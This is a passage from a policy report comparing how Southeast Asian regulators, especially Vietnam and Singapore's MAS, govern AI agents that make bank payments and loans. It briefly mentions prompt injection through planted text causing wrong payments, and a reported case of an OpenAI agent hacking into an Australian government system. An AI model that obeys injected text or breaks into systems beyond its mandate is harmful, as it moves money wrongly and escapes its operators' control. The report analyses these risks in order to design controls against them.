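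Much as with Thailand's guidelines, a firm that ignores either memorandum hasn't broken a rule, but it may have to explain itself to an examiner. The BSP can act if the firm has also breached the IT risk framework. The BSP has said it may issue further regulations if necessary, so a bank that treats the principles as optional may have more work to do later.

### One agent for four countries

It would probably be cheaper for the banking group to run one agent design with settings that vary by country than to build a separate agent for each. The four regulators' requirements overlap enough to make this possible. In each country, the group would need supplier checks, security tests, a board that oversees technology risk, and a manager who answers for the agent. The Philippine principles add an inventory and independent validation, which would be sensible in the other three countries too.

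The four countries differ mostly in which firms they cover and how quickly firms must report problems. If a financial group owned an e-wallet company in each country, the Thai and Philippine guidance on AI would apply to its companies there, but the Indonesian guide would not apply to its Indonesian company. The Philippines requires firms to report major incidents within two hours, while Indonesia allows 24 hours, so the group could design its reporting process around the two-hour deadline and use it in all four countries.

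The hardest question is when an agent's payment needs a person's approval, and the group would have to answer it itself. None of the four regulators sets an amount above which approval is required, and a single amount wouldn't suit every bank. The group might require approval for new suppliers, changed account numbers and any bill at least twice a supplier's usual amount. The last condition would catch the misread invoice in all four countries, though none of their rules specifically requires it.

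*ASEAN Banks Unite for AI Governance and Cybersecurity Advancements* (Virata, 2026) reports that banking associations from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in November 2026 to work towards a common AI governance framework, partly because different countries' rules are difficult to deal with. A shared framework could spare a bank operating in all four countries from answering the same questions in four formats. It couldn't replace the binding rules, because the associations have no power to change them.

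The table compares the four regimes as they stood in early December 2026:

| | Malaysia | Thailand | Indonesia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI document | Bank Negara discussion paper, August 2025 | Bank of Thailand guidelines, September 2025 | OJK guide, April 2025 | BSP principles, June 2026 |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Voluntary | Guidance | Voluntary, but states minimum supervisory expectations |
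| Firms | Financial sector | Financial institutions and payment providers | Commercial banks | All BSP-supervised firms, and vendors that support their AI |
| How it reaches a payment agent | As a use of AI in finance | As an AI system, rated by how the firm uses it | As an "advanced AI system" | As an AI system, under the five principles |
| Binding technology rules | RMiT, revised November 2025 | IT risk regulations of 2019 | OJK's 2022 technology regulation, and Bank Indonesia's payment security rules | IT risk management framework |
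| Testing | Security and resilience tests under RMiT | Testing during development | Measurement of AI risks, and cyber resilience tests under the 2022 regulation | Independent validation and tests against attacks on AI |
| Human oversight | Boards and named senior managers | Board-level governance and accountability | Directors and commissioners | People responsible for AI-assisted decisions, with roles up to the board |
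| If a firm ignores the AI document | No penalty for that alone, but fines for breaching RMiT | No penalty for that alone, but IT risk regulations still apply | No penalty for that alone, but warnings or restrictions for breaching the technology regulation | No penalty for that alone, but the BSP can act on breaches of the IT risk framework |

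## What changes where AI rules are written into law?

If the banking group also used its agents in Vietnam, it would have to follow a national AI law, which none of the other four countries appears to have. Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025. Many of the law's concepts come from the European Union's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026).

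The law sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to later rules. Since November 2026, a bank has had to read four documents together:

| Document | Issued by | What it covers | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on Artificial Intelligence | National Assembly | Risk classes, duties, liability | 1 March 2026 |
| Decree 142 | Government | Paperwork, notification, incident reports | 1 May 2026 |
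| Decision 33 | Prime minister | A list of high-risk systems | 15 August 2026 |
| Circular 53 | State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank | AI in banking, including limits on payments | 15 November 2026 |

### Which systems are high-risk?

Vietnam's AI law sorts systems into three risk classes, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news portal. High-risk systems can significantly harm people's lives, health, rights or interests, or the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems might mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

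Decision 33 lists 46 high-risk systems, 31 of them in transport and two in banking, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The first banking entry covers AI that carries out high-value electronic transactions without prior human inspection, approval or control. The second covers AI that scores applicants and decides on loans without a credit officer's independent approval.

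Both entries depend on whether a person approves the action, so a Vietnamese bank could take its lending agent off the list by having an officer approve each loan. If the officer approved every loan without reading it, the word "independent" would give an inspector some grounds to object. The European Act is stricter because it treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision.

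Circular 53 turns these descriptions into amounts, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026):

| Type of customer | Automated payments are high-risk above | Daily cap on automated payments |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | VND10 million ($380) per payment or VND20 million ($760) a day | VND100 million ($3,800) |
| Institution | VND50 million ($1,900) per payment or VND100 million ($3,800) a day | VND500 million ($19,000) |

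A system that decides on loans by itself is high-risk if it handles loans of VND50 million or more. The threshold applies to each loan, not to the total, so an agent could approve 10,000 loans of VND49 million, worth VND490 billion (about $18.6 million) in all, and still fall below it.

### A loan agent before launch

Suppose a bank in Hanoi buys an agent that approves small business loans of up to VND300 million (about $11,400) and releases the money. As in the Singapore example, it refers any application it doesn't approve to a credit officer. Before launch, the bank would have to take roughly these steps:

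1. The bank works out its legal role. A firm that uses AI in its business is a "deployer". A firm that puts a system into use under its own name is a "provider", even if another company built it. A bank that gives the agent its own brand is probably both, so it can't leave the provider's duties to the seller.
2. It classifies the agent as high-risk and writes a dossier describing the agent's purpose, users, main data and risk controls.
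3. It arranges a conformity assessment, which checks whether the agent meets the law's requirements on risk management, data, records and human oversight. For some listed systems, an approved outside body must do this. For the others, the provider may assess itself. Decision 33 specifies the route for each system.
4. It notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology of the classification through a national online portal.
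5. It sets up continuous monitoring and an emergency stop, and appoints staff with the authority and skill to override the agent, as VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026) describes. It must also tell customers when they are dealing with AI, according to Dân trí's *Giao dịch ngân hàng tự động bằng AI* (2026).

The bank can't launch the agent without a satisfactory conformity assessment. This is a major difference from Singapore, where MAS expects testing but no law requires a bank to show test results before launch. The notification is a weaker check. The provider declares its own risk class and the portal automatically issues an identification code, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). A code therefore doesn't mean anyone at the ministry has examined the agent.

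### After launch

The bank must repeat the assessment after a significant change. A new model or a higher loan limit would probably count, and a reworded prompt probably wouldn't, but many cases are less clear. If a customer complains about an automated decision, a person must review it, and the bank must resolve the complaint based on that review.

If a faulty update made the agent approve 400 unqualified businesses over a weekend, the bank would have to stop the agent, hand the work to its credit officers if necessary, and limit the damage. If the incident counts as serious, the bank must also keep the relevant logs, send a preliminary report within 72 hours in urgent cases or five working days in others, and follow up within 15 days.

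Vietnam's law defines a serious AI incident by the harm it causes or threatens, including significant harm to property. The misread invoice could therefore be a serious incident there if the overpayment were large enough, even though it might not count as an IT incident in Indonesia.

If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even if it ran the system according to the rules. It can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The deployer does not have to pay if the damage was caused entirely by the victim's intentional fault or, in most cases, by an event such as a natural disaster. If an attacker interferes with the system, the attacker is liable, and so is the bank if it was at fault for letting the attack succeed. A prompt injection would probably count as interference, but this is untested.

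### Payments

Before an AI system can make payments automatically, the customer and the bank must sign an agreement. It must state which transactions the customer allows, the limits per payment and per day, how long the permission lasts, and when the bank should suspend it. The customer can cancel at any time. The agreement is similar to the record of a mandate that the Singapore customer lacked when her agent bought the wrong phone.

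The daily cap also improves on the August 2026 draft, which limited each automated payment to just under VND100 million for individuals, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam considers $3,800 cap on AI-approved banking transactions* (2026). As reported, that limit would have allowed ten payments of VND90 million, whereas the second would exceed the final daily cap.

However, the rules fit some agents poorly. The circular's thresholds concern customers' payments, but the supplier-payment agent pays the bank's own bills. Decree 142 also keeps certain internal systems out of the stricter classes. Decision 33's description of high-value transactions might still cover the agent, but a bank could argue that it doesn't. The bank might then have more duties for an agent that pays a customer's VND11 million bill than for one that pays the bank's own VND1 billion bill.

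The circular holds a bank liable for AI that it relies on to provide its services, which wouldn't normally include a personal agent, such as Muse, that a customer brings. The bank could refuse such an agent because there is no signed agreement, but it might not notice one that logged in with the customer's password.

VnExpress notes that online transactions above VND10 million already require the account holder's biometrics, such as a face scan. If the customer only has to scan her face once, when she signs the agreement, an agent can make larger payments alone. If she must scan it each time, she will in effect approve every payment that the circular treats as high-risk because of its size.

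### Does the law address autonomy?

The law never mentions agents and refers to autonomy only in its definition of an AI system. Its risk criteria are the effects on rights and safety, the sector, and the number of people affected. The degree of automation later became one of five criteria for drawing up the high-risk list, according to CAND's *AI Law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*.

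The law does require that people be able to oversee and intervene in all of a system's decisions and actions, and it bans anyone from disabling or faking that oversight. But this doesn't mean a person must approve each action first. If the loan agent releases money two seconds after its decision, an officer with an emergency stop would be too late to prevent that loan, though they could stop the next one.

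Under Circular 53, an institution can't avoid compensating a customer by citing an AI system's autonomy, its technical characteristics or a third party's results, unless another law provides an exemption. MAS takes a similar position on third-party AI, but only in guidelines.

Vietnam's law doesn't tell a bank how to build a safe agent, and it doesn't cover separate credentials for each agent, shared memory, or permissions that pass from one agent to another. IMDA's voluntary framework is more useful on all three, so a Vietnamese bank might reasonably follow it as well.

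### What is still missing?

The law provides for administrative penalties and criminal prosecution, but it sets no fines and leaves the details to the government. As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have issued a decree on penalties under the law. In May the Ministry of Public Security proposed penalties for AI-generated fakes in a separate draft on cybersecurity and personal data, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

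In June, a month after the notification rules took effect, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the national portal had not opened and the government had not announced another formal way to submit notifications. Further guidance on how to carry out conformity assessments was also pending.

There don't yet seem to be any public cases of a bank facing penalties over its AI under these rules. This isn't surprising, because Circular 53 is only a few weeks old and most deadlines haven't passed. For a lending agent on the high-risk list, they depend on when it went into use:

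| Start of use | Deadline under the AI law | Deadline under Circular 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| 15 August to 14 November 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| 15 November 2026 to mid-February 2027 | 1 March 2027 | From launch |
| Later | From launch | From launch |

An older agent can keep running in the meantime unless the authorities find that it poses a serious risk and order the bank to suspend it. The authorities may also have few agents to inspect. An executive at a state-owned bank told VnExpress that most banks still involve people in payments, and that staff at the executive's own bank still review loans.

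### Is a statute better than guidance?

According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the State Bank argued that a unified framework would make AI in banking safer and more consistent, and would protect customers' lawful rights. The firms most likely to follow voluntary guidance are often those that need it least. A statute gives a careless e-wallet company the same basic duties as a careful bank and makes it harder for the company to gain an advantage by skipping them.

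MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong's defence of flexible principles is somewhat persuasive here. A fixed threshold of VND10 million can't distinguish a well-tested agent from a poor one, and it may be outdated in five years.

Vietnam introduced its binding rules quickly. The State Bank released the first draft of its circular around Lunar New Year in February 2026, VietnamPlus reported, and the final version took effect about nine months later, whereas MAS's first expectations will apply almost 23 months after their draft. Vietnam's AI law avoids fixed lists to keep it from becoming obsolete, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The State Bank can change a threshold in its circular without asking the National Assembly to amend the law.

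The more serious objection is that a government may not have the capacity to check what firms tell it. Vietnam largely relies on firms to describe their own systems honestly, and the ministry that receives their paperwork handles everything from surgical robots to air traffic control. If nobody reads the dossiers, they won't make a bad agent safer. The payment agreement and the right to compensation are probably the most valuable parts of Vietnam's rules for now. They depend less on inspectors, because a customer who loses money has her own reason to use them.

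### AI bills elsewhere in the region

Malaysia is probably the closest of the four neighbours to a general AI law. Its government was consulting on a bill in July 2026, but passing the bill and writing the detailed rules would take time.

In 2025, Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted on draft principles for an AI law, which combined two earlier proposals, one on regulating risky AI and the other on promoting innovation.

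Indonesia has favoured presidential regulations, which don't need a vote in parliament. In 2025 its communications ministry was preparing two, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics.

Philippine legislators have filed several AI bills since 2023, some of which would create a new AI agency. A bank there would then have to deal with that agency as well as the central bank.

### Why ASEAN writes guides

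ASEAN has published two voluntary guides on AI. The first, from February 2024, covers traditional AI and resembles an earlier Singapore framework. It advises firms on internal governance, human involvement, day-to-day management and communication with users. A firm should decide whether a person approves each decision, supervises and can step in, or plays no part, based on how likely and severe the harm is. The Hanoi bank could use this to decide which loans need an officer's approval, but the guide doesn't suggest a cutoff amount.

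The second guide, from January 2025, covers generative AI. Its recommendations to governments include testing, incident reporting, security and ways to trace AI-generated content. An agent built on a language model raises all these issues, but the guide wasn't designed for software that can move money.

ASEAN makes decisions by consensus, and its members have agreed not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN has no regulator that could inspect or fine a bank. A binding rule on agents would need the support of Vietnam, which has payment caps, and Singapore, which prefers principles, as well as members with few AI specialists in government. A guide is much easier to agree on because each country can use the parts it likes.

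In April 2026, ASEAN's central bank governors and the heads of financial institutions discussed a common framework for AI in finance, according to the State Bank of Vietnam (2026). The framework could define a serious AI incident or list what a payment mandate should contain, letting a bank use one form in several countries. Each country would still have to decide whether to put it into law.

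## What can a regulator enforce that a test cannot?

A test can show that a bank's payment agent makes mistakes, but the bank can still launch it. A regulator can order the bank to fix the agent, stop using it or hold more capital. MAS has used powers of this kind against Singapore's largest bank, in a case that did not involve AI.

### Notices and guidelines

MAS's *Tenets of Effective Regulation*, a monograph on how it writes rules, defines regulation as making and applying legally enforceable rules. MAS does this through legislation, regulations, directions and notices, a list that does not include guidelines.

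A notice imposes legal requirements on a class of firms, such as all banks, while a directive imposes them on a single firm. Breaching MAS's notice on technology risk is a criminal offence, according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*. Since 2024, the maximum fine for breaching MAS's technology risk requirements has been S$1 million.

According to MAS, a firm that does not follow guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty. But how well it observes them can affect MAS's overall assessment of the firm's risk.

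MAS can also show more easily that a bank has breached a notice than that it has fallen short of guidelines. If a notice allows four hours of downtime and a payment system fails for five, MAS needs little more than the length of the outage to show a breach. If guidelines call for an accurate inventory of AI and a bank has left something out, MAS has to judge how much the omission matters. Omitting a tool that summarises meetings is a minor lapse, but omitting an agent that lends S$3 million a month suggests that the risk department doesn't know about it.

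### What ignoring a guideline can cost

If an MAS inspector found in 2028 that a bank's lending agent had approved loans for a year without a materiality assessment, the bank would not have committed an offence, so MAS would probably start by asking for a plan and a date for fixing the problem. It could also lower its assessment of the bank's controls, inspect the bank more often and require it to hold more capital.

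If the bank still did nothing, MAS could issue a directive to suspend the agent until someone had assessed it, or add a condition to the bank's licence. Unlike the guidelines, a directive is legally binding, so the bank would be breaking the law if it kept the agent running.

MAS has similar options when a bank outsources work. According to Baker McKenzie, MAS can count non-compliance against the bank, speak to the bank's regulators in other countries, and require the bank to change the arrangement or bring the work back in-house. A bank that rents its agent from a software company could lose the agent if it had to bring the work in-house.

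MAS can also use guidelines to judge individuals. When it introduced guidelines on the conduct of senior staff, Baker McKenzie expected them to give the regulator a basis for assessing those staff and starting disciplinary or enforcement action. MAS might use the AI guidelines in a similar way, for example by asking the head of small business lending why she let an agent that nobody had assessed approve loans.

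MAS doesn't publish its risk ratings of individual firms, so outsiders can't tell how often neglecting a guideline leads to any of this. None of it can have happened under the AI guidelines yet, because their first expectations don't apply until October 2027.

### What the technology risk notice requires

The technology risk notice for banks is short, and its main requirements are numerical:

| Subject | What a bank must do |
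|---|---|
| Downtime | Keep unscheduled downtime of each critical system to 4 hours in total in any 12 months |
| Recovery | Set a recovery time objective of no more than 4 hours for each critical system, and validate it by testing at least once every 12 months |
| First report | Notify MAS within 1 hour of discovering a serious incident |
| Full report | Send MAS an analysis of the cause and impact within 14 days, unless MAS allows longer |

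A critical system is one whose failure would significantly disrupt the bank's operations or materially affect its service to customers. The recovery time objective is the longest the bank plans to take to restore a system after it fails. The notice also requires controls to protect customer information.

### An agent that blocks payments

The supplier-payment agent probably isn't a critical system, because most suppliers can wait a day for their money. But it could bring down a system that is. Suppose the agent gets no confirmation for a payment and keeps trying again, thousands of times a minute:

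1. At 9:00 on a day in March, the payment system is overloaded and customers' transfers start to fail.
2. At 9:20, staff discover the problem. The bank now has until 10:20 to notify MAS.
3. At 11:30, after engineers have cut off the agent, transfers work again. The system has been down for two and a half hours.
4. Within 14 days, the bank explains to MAS what happened and why.

The bank has met its recovery objective and has an hour and a half of downtime left for the year. If the same system fails again in August for an hour and 45 minutes, the total reaches four hours and 15 minutes, and the bank has broken the rule even though it recovered quickly both times.

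Analyzing the cause may be the hardest part. The agent may have kept retrying because of its instructions, an update to its model or a confusing error message from the payment system. If the bank recorded only the requests, it couldn't tell which. So the notice gives a bank good reason to log each agent's steps and model version.

The notice is much less useful when an agent sends wrong payments through working systems. An agent could send 500 of them in ten minutes without causing any downtime. The notice counts only the failure of a critical system as a malfunction, so the bank might argue that it had nothing to report. That argument would be weaker if an attacker had caused the payments with planted text, since the notice also covers security breaches.

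The one-hour deadline also depends on the bank discovering the breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). A Singapore bank that discovered such a breach in one of its critical systems would have an hour to tell MAS. But the notice binds the bank, not the agent's developer, so the hour wouldn't begin if the developer discovered the breach first and didn't tell the bank.

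### The DBS case

DBS already had a poor record when its services failed in 2023. Its digital banking had broken down over two days in November 2021, and in February 2022 MAS required it to hold about S$930 million in extra capital.

On 29 March 2023, software faults kept customers out of DBS's digital banking for about ten hours. On 5 May, an error in a program used for system maintenance disrupted online banking, payments and cash machines. The same day, MAS raised DBS's additional capital requirement to about S$1.6 billion.

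The most serious disruption came on 14 October. A contractor made a mistake during work on the cooling system of a data centre that DBS and Citibank both used, and the equipment overheated. DBS switched to its backup data centre, but a network misconfiguration prevented a full recovery there. Customers of the two banks couldn't complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions, and up to 810,000 attempts to reach their digital services failed. In all, DBS suffered five disruptions between March and October.

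On 1 November, MAS barred DBS for six months from acquiring new businesses or changing its IT systems, except for security, regulatory compliance and risk management. DBS also could not close branches or remove cash machines, which customers would need if the app failed again. The bank set aside S$80 million to make its systems more reliable, and later cut chief executive Piyush Gupta's variable pay for the year by 30%.

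The pause ended on 30 April 2024, but MAS kept the extra capital requirement. Two days later, another disruption hit DBS's digital services for part of an evening.

#### How the extra capital works

Banks must hold capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failed systems, bad processes, human error and outside events. MAS multiplied DBS's figure for this risk by 1.5 in 2022 and by 1.8 in 2023.

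A bank with simpler numbers shows the effect. If it has S$10 billion of risk-weighted assets for operational risk and must hold capital equal to 10% of them, it needs S$1 billion. With a multiplier of 1.8, it needs:

S$10 billion × 1.8 × 10% = S$1.8 billion

Unlike with a fine, the bank keeps the extra S$800 million, but it can't distribute the money to shareholders or use it to support new lending until MAS lifts the requirement.

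### Would these powers work on an agent?

The known causes of DBS's failures were faulty software, a coding error and an overheated data centre. No AI agent played a part. But MAS's powers don't depend on the cause, so it could have imposed the same capital requirement and pause if an agent had repeatedly brought down DBS's payment system.

A pause could be a heavier burden for a bank that relied on agents. The bank would probably have to delay new agents and new tools for its existing ones. If a supplier updated its model every month, a bank under a six-month pause would have to skip six updates or persuade MAS that each was necessary for security. Some suppliers might withdraw the old version before the pause ended.

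MAS announced no fine or prosecution over the outages. It relied on supervisory powers that it can also use when a firm neglects guidelines, so the legal difference between a notice and a guideline matters somewhat less in practice. The notice still helped because it set a definite limit against which MAS and the public could measure ten hours of downtime.

The DBS case is a poor guide to failures that nobody notices, because DBS's customers complained within minutes. If an agent overpaid every supplier by 1% on bills of S$100 million a year, the bank would lose S$1 million a year without any disruption to customers, and few suppliers would complain. MAS can act only on what it learns from the bank, the bank's customers or its own inspections.

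Banks already had to test their recovery every year, yet DBS couldn't recover fully when it needed to. A bank can satisfy a testing rule with a test that is too easy.

### Has any firm been penalised over an AI agent?

No financial regulator in Southeast Asia seems to have publicly penalised a firm for something an AI agent did. Most of the region's AI rules and guidance are less than two years old, and few banks have announced agents that move money.

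AI could also be involved in a case without being mentioned in the announcement, since regulators usually describe what went wrong rather than which software caused it. If an agent took down a payment system, the public notice might mention only the outage.

In a case outside finance, an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers, AsiaOne reports. The company would have had the same duty to protect those addresses if a programmer had written the script. The case did not involve an agent acting on its own, because the employee chose to use the script.

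### Three kinds of control compared

| | Test | Enforced limit | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The firm, often with advice from a tester | The firm's managers and engineers | Parliament or the regulator |
| Who checks | The firm's staff or an outside tester | Software | Inspectors and auditors |
| When | Before launch and after changes | Before each action | During inspections and after incidents |
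| What follows a failure | The firm decides whether to fix the agent | The software blocks the action | The regulator can fine or restrict the firm |
| What it catches | Mistakes that testers look for | Amounts, recipients and actions outside the limit | Missing controls and late reports |
| What it misses | Rare failures and new attacks | Wrong actions within the limit | Harm that no rule covers or nobody reports |

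A binding rule helps most when a firm would otherwise choose to use neither tests nor enforced limits, because these have no effect on a firm that doesn't use them.

### A rule that requires a tested limit

A regulator could combine the three. For example, a rule might say that a bank may let an agent send payments only if:

- the payment system enforces a limit that the agent can't change;
- the bank tests that limit every three months and after every relevant update;
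- the bank reports any payment that gets past it.

Suppose an engineer accidentally removes a S$10,000 limit during an update. The agent might still pass all its tests, because it rarely tries to pay more than that. If the bank tested the limit itself by submitting a payment of S$10,001, the payment would go through, and the bank could restore the limit before a misread invoice revealed the problem. Without the rule, a busy team might have skipped that test.

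Testing a simple spending limit takes far less work than testing an agent for rare failures. The limit should produce the same result every time, so a few dozen test payments would cover most of what could go wrong.

MAS already combines controls in this way. Its technology risk notice sets a recovery objective and requires banks to test it. Its cyber hygiene notice requires a second proof of identity to use an administrator's account on a critical system, which makes an enforced limit a legal requirement. Vietnam's daily cap on automated payments is the closest example for agents.

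A bank could still technically satisfy the rule by setting its limit at S$1 billion. The regulator would need to ask how the bank chose the amount, or set a maximum itself.

### The Financial Stability Board's list

The FSB's report of June 2026 gives a regulator some material for such a rule. It lists controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money:

- a person's approval, or two separate authorisations, for transactions above a certain value;
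- restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment;
- a record of every transaction an agent makes.

The second control is stricter than SAFR, the voluntary industry design, which lets routine payments go ahead without human involvement. A bank that applied this control to all payments would save much less time than it hoped. The FSB presents these controls as steps that financial institutions take, so a bank could restrict the agent's payments from customers' accounts but let it pay the bank's own small bills.

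The report also says firms should investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent proposes. It says machines may do most of the monitoring as the number of agents grows, but people and firms remain accountable. It suggests treating agents as "synthetic employees" and adapting human resources controls to them. For a payment agent, this could mean a defined job, a manager and a procedure for removing its access.

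MAS deputy managing director Ho Hern Shin led the group responsible for this work, according to the FSB's press release (2026). The practices are not meant to set an international standard or prescribe one approach, according to the same release. The FSB published its final report in October, still with 12 practices, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

MAS could turn some of these controls into a notice, and it would be well placed to do so after helping to write them.

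### How many firms follow voluntary advice?

The public figures mostly cover firms that helped write or try out the guidance, such as those that commented on IMDA's agent framework. They don't show how many firms rate their agents' risks, enforce spending limits or stop agents that fail a test.

The participants are probably better prepared than a small lender that recently bought an agent and hasn't heard of the framework.

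It would help to know how many agents can move money, what share of them have an enforced limit, how many payments those limits block, and how many wrong payments get through. No regulator in the region seems to publish any of these figures. Bank Negara's survey of AI use in Malaysia shows that a central bank can collect data from a whole sector, and the bank could add questions about controls. MAS could do the same once firms have their inventories, and publish totals without naming firms.

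Singapore's government is starting to collect some of this information about its own AI agents. GovTech, its technology agency, is developing an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). Tin Pei Ling, an MP, has proposed a wider registry that would let anyone dealing with an agent verify its identity and mandate. The government hasn't decided whether the country needs one.

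### When MAS has made its guidance binding

MAS has turned guidance into law before. These are two of the clearest cases:

| Subject | Guidance | Binding notice issued | Notice in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber hygiene | Technology risk guidelines of 2013 | August 2019 | August 2020 |
| Banks' outsourcing | Outsourcing guidelines of 2004, revised in 2016 | December 2023 | December 2024 |

MAS took a few basic cyber hygiene measures from much longer guidelines and made them binding in a notice, leaving the rest as guidelines. Firms must secure administrators' accounts, install security updates, write down security standards, protect their networks, guard against malicious software and use stronger authentication. MAS proposed the notice in September 2018, two months after the healthcare group SingHealth disclosed the theft of 1.5 million patients' data. MAS may have been planning it already,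 but a large incident makes a binding rule easier to justify.

The outsourcing notice requires banks to keep a register of their outsourced services, check suppliers before hiring them and put certain protections in their contracts. A bank that buys an agent as an outsourced service may therefore already have binding duties in how it deals with the supplier, even though the expectations about the AI itself come from guidelines.

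The cyber hygiene measures took about seven years to become binding, and outsourcing took 20. Agents are changing much faster than outsourcing contracts did. If MAS moved as quickly as it did on cyber hygiene, the October 2026 guidelines would lead to a binding notice around 2033.

The cyber hygiene case also suggests which requirements might become binding first. MAS picked measures that were already common, cheap and easy to inspect. For agents, a separate identity for each one, an off switch and a log of its payments would fit that description, but a requirement that an agent be "sufficiently reliable" would not.

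### Will Singapore go further?

Parliament has asked the government several times when it would make its advice on agents enforceable. In May 2026, MP Sylvia Lim asked what would prompt the government to turn IMDA's framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The digital ministry named no trigger in its reply (MDDI, 2026). It said that agents' uses and the right safeguards were still evolving, and that the ministry and sector regulators would keep watching.

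In another reply that July, MDDI (2026) listed three considerations: how a firm uses the technology, what harm it might cause, and whether existing measures address that harm. The ministry added that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but help agencies shape later policy. It cited the MAS guidelines, then in draft, as an example.

The case for a new rule depends on the type of failure. If an agent takes down a payment system, the technology risk notice already applies, and a new law would add little. The case is stronger if an agent sends hundreds of wrong payments without an outage, because the existing notice has a gap there, or if a customer's own agent buys the wrong phone, because no existing rule makes clear who should pay.

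Josephine Teo, the minister, said in July that the errors and risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). On 6 October, she told Parliament in a written reply that Singapore was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, and called for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach". MPs had asked about agents after the breach in Australia, and Teo said that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent.

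The next day, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). Incident reporting rules are also under review. Asked whether AI developers have to notify the authorities promptly, he said that Singapore welcomes developers who take responsibility but can't simply wait for others to report an attack.

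Neither of them gave a date, defined "high-risk" for agents or promised legislation. MAS issued its AI guidelines on the same day as Tan Kiat How's answer, so banks already have more specific expectations to meet than most other firms. Requiring developers to report incidents would probably help banks more than giving banks another general duty, because a bank can't report a breach that only the developer has seen.

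### The case for staying voluntary

Testing methods are one good reason to wait before legislating. MDDI has said that testing standards and technical solutions for AI risks are still developing and that it will update its policies as they mature. The judge models in the national AI institutes' tests often disagreed with human graders. If a law had required banks to use those models, banks would have had to rely on their mistaken grades.

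Methods of identifying agents are also still in development. AsiaOne reports that IMDA is working with Google, Cloudflare and others to find out whether the internet's domain name system, which connects web addresses to computers, could also identify agents. MAS is developing an approach for finance, and the payment companies have their own. If a law required one of these methods in 2026, banks might have to replace it in 2028.

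Voluntary advice is also easier to revise, as IMDA's quick update of its framework showed. But binding rules can also be made quickly. Vietnam's central bank brought its circular into force in less time than MAS took to finalise its guidelines, and MAS can issue or amend a notice without new legislation.

Regulators rely on cooperation from firms, which may be hard to replace. Firms gave IMDA detailed accounts of their agents, and eight of them helped MAS develop SAFR. They might share less if describing a failed control could lead to a fine. But banks already have to report serious outages to MAS within an hour, and they still work with it on voluntary projects. A regulator could also protect firms that report a mistake early and penalise those that hide one.

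The worry about immature methods applies mainly to rules that specify a method. The technology risk notice requires a bank to recover within four hours but lets it choose the backup system. MAS could similarly require a bank to be able to stop any payment agent within five minutes, and to report wrong payments by agents once they exceed S$100,000 in a month. The bank could meet both requirements with its choice of model, test or identity system.
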